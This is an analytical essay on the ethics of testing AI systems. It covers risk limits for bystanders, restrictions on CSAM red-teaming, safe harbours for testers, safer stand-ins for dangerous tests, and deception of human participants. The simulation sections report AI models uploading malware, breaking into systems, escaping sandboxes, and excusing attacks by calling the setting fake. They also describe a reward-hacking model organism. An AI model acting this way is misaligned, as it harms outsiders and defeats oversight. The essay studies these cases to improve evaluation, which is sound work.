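An evaluator also has to decide whether a limit applies to each person or to the test as a whole, since the number alone doesn't determine this. Suppose a test exposes each of a million people to an independent one-in-a-million chance of serious harm. It easily meets a limit of one in 100,000 per person. But the chance that it seriously harms at least one person is about 63%, far above the 0.5% limit if that limit applies to the test as a whole.

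Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, proposed in 2003 that it is acceptable to expose people to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving comes reasonably close to meeting this standard, because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone gains from being able to travel. AI testing does worse. A developer can endanger a shop's server, but the shop can't impose a comparable risk on the developer, and the developer keeps the revenue from the model. The shop gains if testing makes AI attacks less likely, but only when the developer acts on the results. The arrangement would be fairer if the developer paid for any damage and published the results.

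Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, defends a related limit for research that offers children no medical benefit. Such research may expose them to no more risk than daily life does, because Binik considers the risks of daily life part of a reasonable trade-off between safety and the ability to lead a meaningful life. This argument doesn't transfer easily to AI testing. A shopkeeper accepts some risk of attack to sell things online, but an evaluator's agent adds to that risk without helping the shopkeeper sell anything.

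T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) suggests asking whether the evaluator could justify the test to each person it might affect. On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every set of principles that allowed it. Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time, so small gains to many people do not together outweigh a grave loss to one.

Philosophers who accept this approach disagree about when to assess the complaints. Before the test, each of the million people can complain only about a one-in-a-million risk, and a modest benefit might justify that. Afterwards, somebody may well have lost their livelihood. Counting only the earlier complaint would let an evaluator justify any number of serious injuries by spreading the risk across enough people, but counting only the later one, and ignoring how improbable it was, would again ban every risk.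 A sensible compromise is to ask how likely the test is to leave anyone with such a serious complaint.

Justifiability explains more than the other two replies. It gives an evaluator a reason to limit the chance that a test seriously harms anyone, to lower that limit as the harm gets worse, and to care whether the people at risk get anything in return. But evaluators can easily persuade themselves that a shopkeeper would have understood, so they still need a numerical limit set in advance.

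### Bystanders in medical research

Medical researchers faced a similar decision over whether to deliberately infect volunteers with Zika, a virus that can cause severe birth defects, to help develop a vaccine. Volunteers in such a study, called a human challenge trial, can consent, but they might infect other people who have not. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues served on an expert panel that reviewed the idea, and then wrote about the problem in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018).

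The Hastings Center reports that the panel concluded such a trial might be justifiable in principle, with adequate protection for volunteers and bystanders, but was not justifiable at the time. Others were already planning field trials of candidate vaccines, and it wasn't clear that deliberately infecting people would speed up the work enough to justify the risk. The panel therefore weighed the risk to bystanders against the likely benefit rather than treating it as an absolute bar.

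US research rules give bystanders little protection. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, the rules set no specific limit on the risks that a study may impose on people outside it, and do not require their consent. Holly Fernandez Lynch, one of Shah's co-authors, finds this hard to reconcile with the moral equality of bystanders and participants. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* describes a dispute over whether ethics boards should consider outsiders at all, since the federal rules mention only risks to subjects. Others reply that researchers have a duty to avoid causing harm. They are surely right, since an illness caused by a study is as bad for a neighbour as for a participant.

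A serious argument supports treating participants and bystanders differently. Researchers use participants to get their results, while any harm to bystanders is a side effect, which is often easier to justify. This may explain why a study can go ahead without asking everyone nearby, but it doesn't show that bystanders should bear unlimited risk. The argument is also less convincing when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's server because it needs something there to finish its task. Even if the developer didn't intend this, the agent has used the stranger's property as a means.

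Shah and colleagues proposed extra review for some studies. The University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* describes two conditions for it: substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and disputed risks combined with benefits that depend heavily on circumstances. Funding agencies would identify such studies and refer them to a small group drawn from a national list of reviewers, including scientists, ethicists and patient representatives. Testing a capable agent on the open internet arguably meets both conditions, because outsiders can't protect themselves from a test they don't know about, and the test's value depends on whether anyone acts on the result. But a developer that pays for its own tests has no funding agency to stop it, so applying the proposal there would require a regulator or a binding commitment by the company.

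### When the law forbids the check

Research law may be too lenient about bystanders, but the law on child sexual abuse images has been too strict, because it stopped developers from checking whether their models could produce them. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, noted in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) that firms could not directly red-team for this material without risking prosecution. Most companies relied on indirect and imperfect methods, according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

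The indirect methods can miss a great deal. Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, suggests that a model able to depict both children and naked adults can combine the two. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports a harmless experiment on whether removing one concept from the training data prevents such combinations. The computer scientist Elissa Redmiles and colleagues filtered out about 94% of a model's training data for a concept such as children, but the model could still depict a child wearing glasses. These preliminary results suggest that a developer can't assume that filtering its training data has solved the problem.

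On 12 November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations run the direct test. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. It cited a rise in the foundation's reports of AI-made abuse material, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report concerns a web page, which may hold many images. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, although the number in the most severe category rose.

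The UK government gave its legal reasons in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which says that without testing, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. The government also sought the power to make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for an authorised tester to break the safety conditions. In the House of Lords on 27 November, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

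Parliament has since passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It lets the Secretary of State create a defence for people authorised to test whether a technology could produce prohibited material, including extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent. This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence until the Secretary of State makes regulations, both Houses of Parliament approve them, and the Secretary of State authorises those particular testers. None of this appears to have happened by early December 2026, so a British developer that produced an abuse image during a test could still face prosecution.

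The NSPCC, a British children's charity, supports the plan but wants the tests to be mandatory, according to The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery*. This is a fair objection, because a legal defence helps companies that already want to test but doesn't require testing by those that would rather not know the results.

A harder objection is that an authorised tester may commit the wrong that the law exists to prevent. If making the image harms the child, a licence from the Secretary of State doesn't remove the harm. The best answer is to design the test to make as few images as possible. The tester can stop after one success, which is enough to show that the model can make such images, and a repeat test after a successful repair should produce none. The licence conditions could also forbid any attempt to depict a real child, and require software to check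 and delete the output so that people seldom have to see it.

A model trained on photographs of real children might still reproduce one of their faces, so someone who thinks the constraint is absolute should reject the British plan. Someone who holds a threshold view could accept it, because a few images, deleted immediately, may prevent offenders from making thousands. The threshold view seems better, but it supports only tests that lead to repairs. It doesn't justify making images for a published comparison of models, or using a known victim's likeness for realism.

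US federal law did not protect such testing when Mithani wrote in September 2025, and Congress does not appear to have changed that since. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law on possession, but testers there can still face federal prosecution. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had federal authorisation to handle the images, so Thorn's engineers had to wait for authorised partners to report how its models were performing. One engineer told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky, so the uncertainty probably discourages some lawful work too.

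Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. The Justice Department could instead promise not to prosecute, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Critics fear that offenders would pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn would protect only a company's employees and contractors. This would exclude most impostors, but also any independent researcher the company had not chosen.

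### Safe harbours for other good-faith testers

Independent researchers face similar trouble with much less disturbing tests. A developer's usage policy typically forbids prompts that draw out undesirable answers, even legal ones, and breaking it violates the terms of service. A researcher who gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice during a test may therefore lose their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) examined the policies of seven leading developers. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

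In an open letter published with the paper, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies for two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension. The two are separate because a company can cut off a researcher's access halfway through a study without suing. In 2025, Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer affected.

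In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The policy binds federal prosecutors but does not stop companies from suing, and it covers only security research. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, researchers who bypass technical locks to study other faults may still be liable under copyright law. So a researcher might have more protection when looking for a way to steal a model's data than when looking for racial bias, a difference that is hard to defend ethically.

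The Justice Department's policy can also cover researchers who never asked the owner's permission, provided they take care to avoid harm. This is more lenient than the rule against attacking systems without consent. Some unrequested security research is probably acceptable, such as when a careful person notices a flaw in a public website and reports it without taking anything. That example doesn't justify releasing an agent onto strangers' networks, because the agent may do things that no careful person chose. A developer's safe harbour doesn't justify it either, since a company can permit attacks only on its own products.

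A test done in good faith can still cause harm. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tells testers in its practitioner's guide never to create illegal material or cause real harm. Someone checking whether a tool can undress people in photographs should use synthetic images or pictures of objects, even where it would be legal to make such images of real people. A safe harbour should protect only testers who follow such limits.

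### An exclusion rule in official guidance

Voluntary guidance published in October 2026 by three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, excludes some tests that use AI as the attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* advises developers to red-team the measures that keep AI agents under control before relying on them. People and AI systems can both do the red-teaming, but developers should use AI only where actions outside the test's scope "could not result in harm to critical systems".

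The rule is stricter than a probability limit. Read literally, "could not" excludes even a one-in-a-billion chance, which brings back the problem with banning every risk. A more workable reading is that the attacking agent must have no plausible route to a critical system, even if some barriers fail. Under the same guidance, developers should expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes frequently, so an evaluator can't satisfy the rule by assuming that a sandbox will hold.

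The rule protects only critical systems. A small firm's web server may not count as one, in which case its owner has to rely on the guidance's other precautions. The agencies list AI red-teaming for critical systems as an area for future work, so they evidently consider the question unsettled.

Even so, the rule excludes some tests that the system's owner has agreed to. Suppose a power company wants an AI attacker to test the controls on an agent that helps run its grid. The rule would keep the attacker away from the live grid even though the company owns the equipment and consents to the test. This is right, because the people who could lose their electricity have not consented.

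## Replacing a harmful test with a safer stand-in

A stand-in is a safer task, material, system or simulated person that an evaluator uses in place of a dangerous or vulnerable one. For example, a power company that must keep an AI attacker away from its live grid could copy part of the grid's control system and let the AI attack the copy. Whether the company should use the copy depends on the necessity test, which allows a risky method only if no safer one would answer the same question roughly as well.

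The necessity test is weaker than an exclusion rule, because it allows a risky method when every safer one falls short. Passing the test isn't enough to justify a method, since a dangerous experiment may be the only way to learn something that isn't worth the danger.

### Animals, pathogens and funding rules

The best-known version of this idea comes from animal research. In 1959 the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch asked experimenters to replace animals with something that can't suffer, to reduce the number of animals they still used, and to refine their procedures so that those animals suffered less. An AI evaluator can follow the same order, starting by replacing a real network with a simulated one. If only a real network will do, the evaluator can limit the number of runs, since going from 50 runs to 500 exposes outsiders ten times as often but only cuts the margin of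 error to about a third. The evaluator can also end each run as soon as the agent has shown the skill being tested.

The Nuremberg Code protects experimental subjects by requiring that an experiment's results be unobtainable by other means. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that this necessity test applies with greater force when a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. Other scientists had, for example, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed between ferrets, which researchers use as a rough guide to how flu passes between people.

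They base their estimate of the danger on a rate of two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in US high-containment laboratories. Ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. They put the chance that such an infection spreads widely at 10% or more. By these figures, the whole programme has a nearly 2% chance of starting a large outbreak.

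Lipsitch and Galvani also thought the safer methods would be more useful. Researchers can model viral proteins on a computer, study a single protein, or compare strains that already circulate. The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes, and the mutations that helped the laboratory strains attach to human cells did not help more recent wild strains do so. A list of dangerous mutations from a few altered strains is therefore a poor guide to what will appear in nature. Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that a full understanding of how flu spreads between people will eventually require whole viruses. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, notes that their argument concerns marginal benefits, meaning that what the dangerous experiment would add to the safer ones has to be worth the additional risk.

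In 2017 the necessity test became a condition of US funding. OSTP (2017), the White House science office, issued guidance in January, and HHS, the federal health department, adopted the same criterion in December. A project that created an unusually dangerous pathogen could receive funding only if there were no "feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" at lower risk. HHS later reviewed two projects that an earlier funding pause had stopped, found that neither had such an alternative, and approved both with changes to lower the risk and increase the benefit.

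Evans (2018) objected in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that almost any experiment would pass a requirement that no safer one can answer the same question. Changing the method usually changes the question slightly, so a safer experiment rarely answers exactly the same one. Defenders of gain-of-function research claimed, for instance, that only making a virus transmissible could prove that this could happen. Evans replied that they justified the work by its benefits to public health, and that other experiments could often provide those benefits. A government-commissioned risk and benefit analysis found the dangerous methods uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 goals in influenza research and 3 of 13 in coronavirus research.

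Evans also considered the objection that scientists should be free to choose their own questions. Society already limits that freedom to protect human subjects, and asking a scientist to pick a related question with less risk restricts it only a little further. In a draft, the government's advisory board on biosecurity (NSABB, 2022) reached much the same view. It proposed asking whether there was a safer way of "obtaining the benefits sought in the research".

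In July 2026 a stricter policy overtook the proposal. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier rules and banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. Borderline projects go to a new independent review body, which must make sure they fall outside the ban.

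The new policy doesn't require a check for safer methods, although the review body will write its own criteria and could restore that check. The policy still pushes scientists towards stand-ins, because it requires borderline applicants to change their experiments to stay outside the ban and doesn't restrict most purely computational research. The ban is also less absolute than the policy's opening, which rules out such research "in any circumstance", because a footnote to the definition calls for weighing any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

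In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Replacing a necessity test with an exclusion rule creates this risk because it also stops research that has no good substitute. The ban covers only federal money, so a company paying for its own experiments could continue, though the US government urges privately funded institutions to adopt equivalent oversight.

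### What "about as well" demands

A stand-in nearly always loses some validity, so requiring equally good results would allow most risky tests to go ahead. Evans gives an example with invented figures. One experiment has a 90% chance of producing a vaccine that saves 10 million people and a 0.01% chance of causing a pandemic that kills a billion. On average it saves 9 million people and kills 100,000, a net gain of 8.9 million lives. A second experiment has the same probabilities, but its vaccine would save 9.9 million people and its accident would kill 10 million. Its net gain is 8.909 million lives, 9,000 more than the first. Read literally, "equally efficacious" would disqualify the second experiment because its vaccine is 1% less effective.

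Evaluators can often make up for a safer test's lower accuracy by setting a stricter pass mark. Suppose a risky test flags 95 of every 100 dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 of every 100 harmless ones. A safer stand-in with the same pass mark flags only 85 of the dangerous ones. If the evaluator makes the mark strict enough for the stand-in to flag 95, it might also wrongly flag 25 of the harmless ones. The stand-in would then lead to 15 more unnecessary restrictions per 100 harmless models than the risky test, but it wouldn't put strangers in danger.

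This suggests a workable meaning for "about as well". The evaluator sets the stand-in's pass mark so that it misses no more dangerous models than the risky test would. The stand-in is good enough if its extra false alarms do less damage than the risk it removes. A stand-in with no connection to the real danger fails, because it would have to flag about 95 harmless models to catch 95 dangerous ones. The comparison still takes ethical judgement, particularly when a false alarm would keep a useful medical system from patients.

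Who writes the question also matters, because the wording can determine whether the test needs a real target. Answering "Can this agent break into live commercial networks?" more or less requires a live commercial network. But the developer actually has to decide whether to restrict the agent's access to hacking tools, and an evaluator can inform that decision without one. An evaluator keen to run the dramatic test will be tempted by the first wording, so somebody should establish which decision the test is meant to inform before anyone proposes a design.

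### Harmless organisms and written plans

Evaluators can't ask novices to make a biological weapon to find out whether AI would help them, so they usually ask for written answers or plans, and occasionally for laboratory work with a harmless organism. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to check such proxies. Researchers would describe many tasks along common dimensions, measure how similar the tasks are, and test whether performance on one predicts performance on similar ones. Their example of a sufficient result is a proxy that explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That leaves up to three quarters unexplained, which seems a weak basis for releasing a model. Researchers also can't check whether performance on the most dangerous task they may ethically run predicts performance on making the weapon itself.

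Written tasks are quick and cheap, and nobody has to handle physical materials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covered eight sets of them. Experts with only the internet took four of the sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities. This is strong evidence that AI can supply knowledge that novices lack, but it provides little evidence about whether they could use it at a laboratory bench. A good written plan can also be dangerous if it concerns a real weapon, so even this stand-in needs secure storage or a harmless subject.

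*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Its 153 volunteers were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions or scientific help. All of them could use the internet, and one group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

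Very few people in either group completed the core sequence, but the AI group got further before failing and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group succeeded, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy culture or careful handling looks like.

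The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. By that standard the trial is more reassuring than its lack of power suggests, because the 95% interval for completing the core sequence has an upper limit of 2.62, well below five. But the trial cannot rule out a doubling, and whether that would be tolerable depends on how many people might try and how much harm one success could do.

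If a harmless task is easier than the dangerous one in every respect, people who fail at it would probably fail at the dangerous one too, but success proves little. If it is harder, success is alarming and failure proves little. The laboratory trial was easier in some ways, since the volunteers didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because they couldn't ask an expert for help or study between sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks. A determined group could avoid all three of these limits, so the low completion rates are good evidence about unaided beginners with mid-2025 models and much weaker evidence about anyone else. The paper warns against using its results as an estimate of the worst case.

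A harmless task also can't show whether a model would refuse the dangerous one, so a developer would need a separate test of the safeguards.

Newer models and better tools can overturn a reassuring test result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a system's abilities but never an upper bound. In one set of cybersecurity tasks, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can prove a skill is absent, but a model's failure is still some evidence of absence if the evaluator has tried at least as hard as a plausible attacker would.

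None of this justifies using a real pathogen, because doing so would not resolve the doubts about newer models, more skilled users and longer attempts.

### Replaying an incident in simulation

Simulation lets evaluators study how an agent behaves around strangers without putting real people at risk. In one of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library during a test in which it accidentally had internet access. Anthropic then built a similar situation on an imitation internet. The model had to find a hidden piece of information that it could get only by going outside the scope of the task. An AI auditor ran each scene and tried to draw out bad behaviour.

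A run counted as severely harmful if the model, for example, faked an identity, deceived a person, planted malicious software or broke into a third party's system. Of Mythos 5's 150 runs, 82% were severely harmful. The rate was much lower for two newer models, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic hesitates to apply these rates to the real world. In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it thought the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. In the rest, it treated everything as simulated. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after calling the environment a simulation. They were right, and breaking into a simulated company harmed no one. Some of the auditor's messages may have revealed the simulation, since an AI wrote them and they could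 sound AI-written.

The harm rate in such a test is the share of runs in which the model concludes the setting is fake, multiplied by how often it then does harm. For example, a model that concludes this in 60% of runs, and does harm in half of those, has a harm rate of 30%. If a more convincing simulation reduces the 60% to 20%, the harm rate falls to 10% even though the model hasn't changed. Part of the newer models' improvement came about this way, because they were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that the setting was fake. More reassuringly, they were also less likely to do harm when they did conclude this.

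The harmful runs still matter even though the models had guessed correctly that they were in a simulation. In the real incident, Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation, and it was wrong. When Anthropic replayed parts of that record with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its statements about simulation may therefore have been partly an excuse. A model that will attack whatever it calls fake is dangerous if it sometimes calls real things fake, so evaluators need to measure how often it does.

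The rates also depend heavily on the choice of stand-in. In a second set of scenarios, the models had coding tasks that they could complete only by getting out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5.1 never tried to, although it had done serious harm in a third of the first set of runs. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 70%. Anthropic warns that its auditor was actively looking for misbehavior, and that nobody knows how often such tasks come up in ordinary use.

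Even so, the simulation easily passes the necessity test. Running Mythos 5 on the real internet again would give a more realistic rate, but the developer doesn't need one to decide what to do. A model that does severe harm in 82% of runs in a plausible simulation needs more training or tighter control, whatever the true rate is. Anthropic has since made these scenarios a standard part of its pre-release testing, where it will learn more from a high score than from a low one.

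### Models trained to misbehave

Some faults are too rare in ordinary models to study directly, so researchers train a model to have them, often calling it a "model organism" by analogy with laboratory mice and fruit flies. Anthropic used one in a simplified replay of another 2026 incident, an attack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face. This model organism was a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to score well instead of doing it properly. It carried out the simulated attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did.

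A comparison like this can point to a cause, which watching ordinary models can't do. Here it suggests that rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks may also make it more likely to attack outsiders. It doesn't show that normal training has this effect, because Anthropic deliberately encouraged the cheating. The uncertainty around the 38% is also wide (roughly 26% to 52%). Researchers can also test their monitors on a model they know is flawed.

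Much of this work can use small models on isolated computers. A small model that tends to cheat can't do much damage even if somebody steals it, and researchers can afford to train many versions and change one thing at a time. As with other stand-ins, the drawback is a loss of validity. A small model may be unable to plan a long deception, and repairs may work differently on a fault that researchers put in on purpose than on one that arose by accident.

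The Opus variant was not a small model. A weaker one might have managed the simulated break-ins, because Anthropic kept them simple to measure willingness to attack rather than skill. But how far a habit of cheating spreads into other behaviour could depend on how capable the model is, and researchers can settle that only by testing a capable one. Under the necessity test, they would start with a small model and move to a larger one only to answer a specific question that tests on the small one couldn't.

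Deliberately training a worse model resembles the research that the US government has stopped funding. In both cases, scientists create something more dangerous than what they started with to learn how the danger arises, and it could spread through an accident, theft or published instructions. The comparison helps identify the risks to worry about, but the two kinds of research differ in several ways.

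When researchers study how easily a virus spreads, the property they increase is also what makes it more dangerous. A model can be willing to do harm without being able to, so researchers can increase its willingness while keeping its ability low. Lipsitch and Galvani also worried that one infected laboratory worker could start a chain of infection that would continue without anyone's help. By contrast, a stolen copy of a small model does nothing until somebody runs it, and then it can do little that a freely available model couldn't.

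Comparing a highly capable model to a pathogen can understate the danger. Unlike a virus, an agent may search for a way out of the laboratory to complete its task. A thief can also copy a model perfectly at almost no cost, and could then train out the fault to use the model's skills for something else. Lipsitch and Galvani could start from a recorded rate of laboratory infections, but no comparable long-run record exists of accidents with deliberately flawed models. Something close to the precautions for dangerous pathogens therefore seems reasonable for a flawed version of a leading model, but would mostly waste time for a small one.

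Lipsitch and Galvani did not ask for heightened scrutiny of research that describes naturally occurring pathogens, since those are already in circulation. Evaluators can similarly study faults that released models already have. Mythos 5, for example, was not meant to be reckless, but it did severe harm in most of its simulated runs. Researchers can use it to study recklessness without training a worse model.

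## Consent and deception in tests that involve people

Simulated people are poor substitutes for real ones when testing how people react to an AI system. An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot can change political opinions, or whether people follow its bad advice, eventually has to test it on real people. Normally, participants are told what the test involves and agree to it first. But people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them, so telling them everything can distort the results.

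Telling participants that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can change how much it does. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants talked to a chatbot about one of 60 British policy proposals. Some first saw a card that revealed the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, and the smallest estimated reduction was 2 points. The researchers had picked issues on which an earlier study found AI persuasive, so the effect may be smaller on other topics.

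### When researchers may deceive people

Under research ethics rules, deception is an exception that researchers must justify. The Common Rule, the US regulation for federally funded research, follows *The Belmont Report* in requiring that the study pose minimal risk (roughly that of daily life or a routine examination) and that participants receive a later explanation where appropriate. To waive or alter consent, an ethics board must also find that researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise and that the change does not harm participants' rights or welfare. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids deception about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, and it lets participants withdraw their data once they learn the truth.

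The word "practicably" is the easiest part to abuse. A study needs deception if knowing the truth would change the behaviour the researchers want to measure, but not merely because people would refuse to take part. If most people would refuse once they understood the study, that is a reason not to run it on them.

Researchers can often ask volunteers in advance to agree that they may be misled about the study's purpose. The Common Rule recognises such agreements for brief, harmless experiments on adults. Volunteers still can't weigh a risk they don't know about, so the hidden part has to be something few people would mind.

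*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) limited what it hid from participants. They talked to a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size, which they didn't know at first. The researchers told them partway through the session, then ran more conversations. The conversations were about everyday opinions and avoided personal decisions about health, money or safety, and participants could stop at any time. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an AI agent that had a hidden incentive when it gave people advice. The researchers asked participants whether they planned to act on the advice, and explained the incentive and the study's purpose before the session ended. The timing matters because someone could follow the advice before a later explanation reached them.

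A debriefing also has to undo the false belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the increase. But the people it had misled rated it as more informative than the people it had argued out of the theory did, and they reported more trust in AI. Telling participants only that the conversation was part of a study might therefore do little, so researchers should correct the specific falsehoods. The effects of persuasion can last if nobody corrects them. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about half the effect of short political conversations remained after a month in Britain, and a third in the US.

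### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post opinions there for others to argue against and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds, so deltas roughly measure persuasion.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 of the accounts in *How Far Did They Go?*. For each post, AI models produced sixteen candidate replies, a model picked the best one, and the account posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic, some came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, and some drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the person's earlier posts.

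The account claimed an identity or experience of its own in 42.9% of the comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the roles. The researchers said that they had reviewed every comment to make sure it was harmless, so a human reader approved these claims. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. They may have wanted to stop the models from refusing.

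The faculty's ethics committee advised the researchers in advance to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full, according to the university's account quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch learned that the researchers did not take it. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it also told the forum's moderators that the risks were "minimal" and the insights important.

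The researchers' main defence was that they couldn't have run the study if they had disclosed that an AI wrote the comments. This is only partly true. In the political studies that Vanguard describes, participants knew in advance that they would talk to an AI, and it still moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* points out that the participants in such studies volunteered, and that a conversation somebody knows to be an experiment differs from a real campaign. The Reddit study was more realistic in both respects. But the researchers could have kept that realism without having an AI pose as a rape victim, by telling the models never to invent a life story.

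The researchers could also have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. The moderators could have announced that some accounts would be AI for a few months without saying which, and members who disliked the idea could have stayed away. This would have made people more suspicious and the results somewhat less realistic. The moderators might also have said no, in which case the researchers should have gone elsewhere. In a reply quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the moderators rejected the argument that the experiment was new, because other researchers had studied AI manipulation extensively without using people who hadn't consented.

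Whether the risk was minimal depends on what counts as harm. According to the AI Incident Database, the researchers argued that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. But a survivor of abuse who confides in a supposed fellow survivor can be hurt by learning the truth, even if every argument was sensible. Most members were probably only slightly annoyed, but the forum itself may have suffered more. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Jaidka and Ahmed similarly think that rules built around individual consent overlook harm to communities. An ethics board that considers only the risk to each of the forum's 3.8 million members will find it negligible and approve a study even if it ruins the forum.

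The disclosure was also poor. The researchers had planned a "disclosure step" (Ho, 2025), but it consisted of telling the moderators on 17 March, after the experiment was over. The moderators told ordinary members on 26 April, forty days later. Someone who had read a few of the comments and not returned might never find out.

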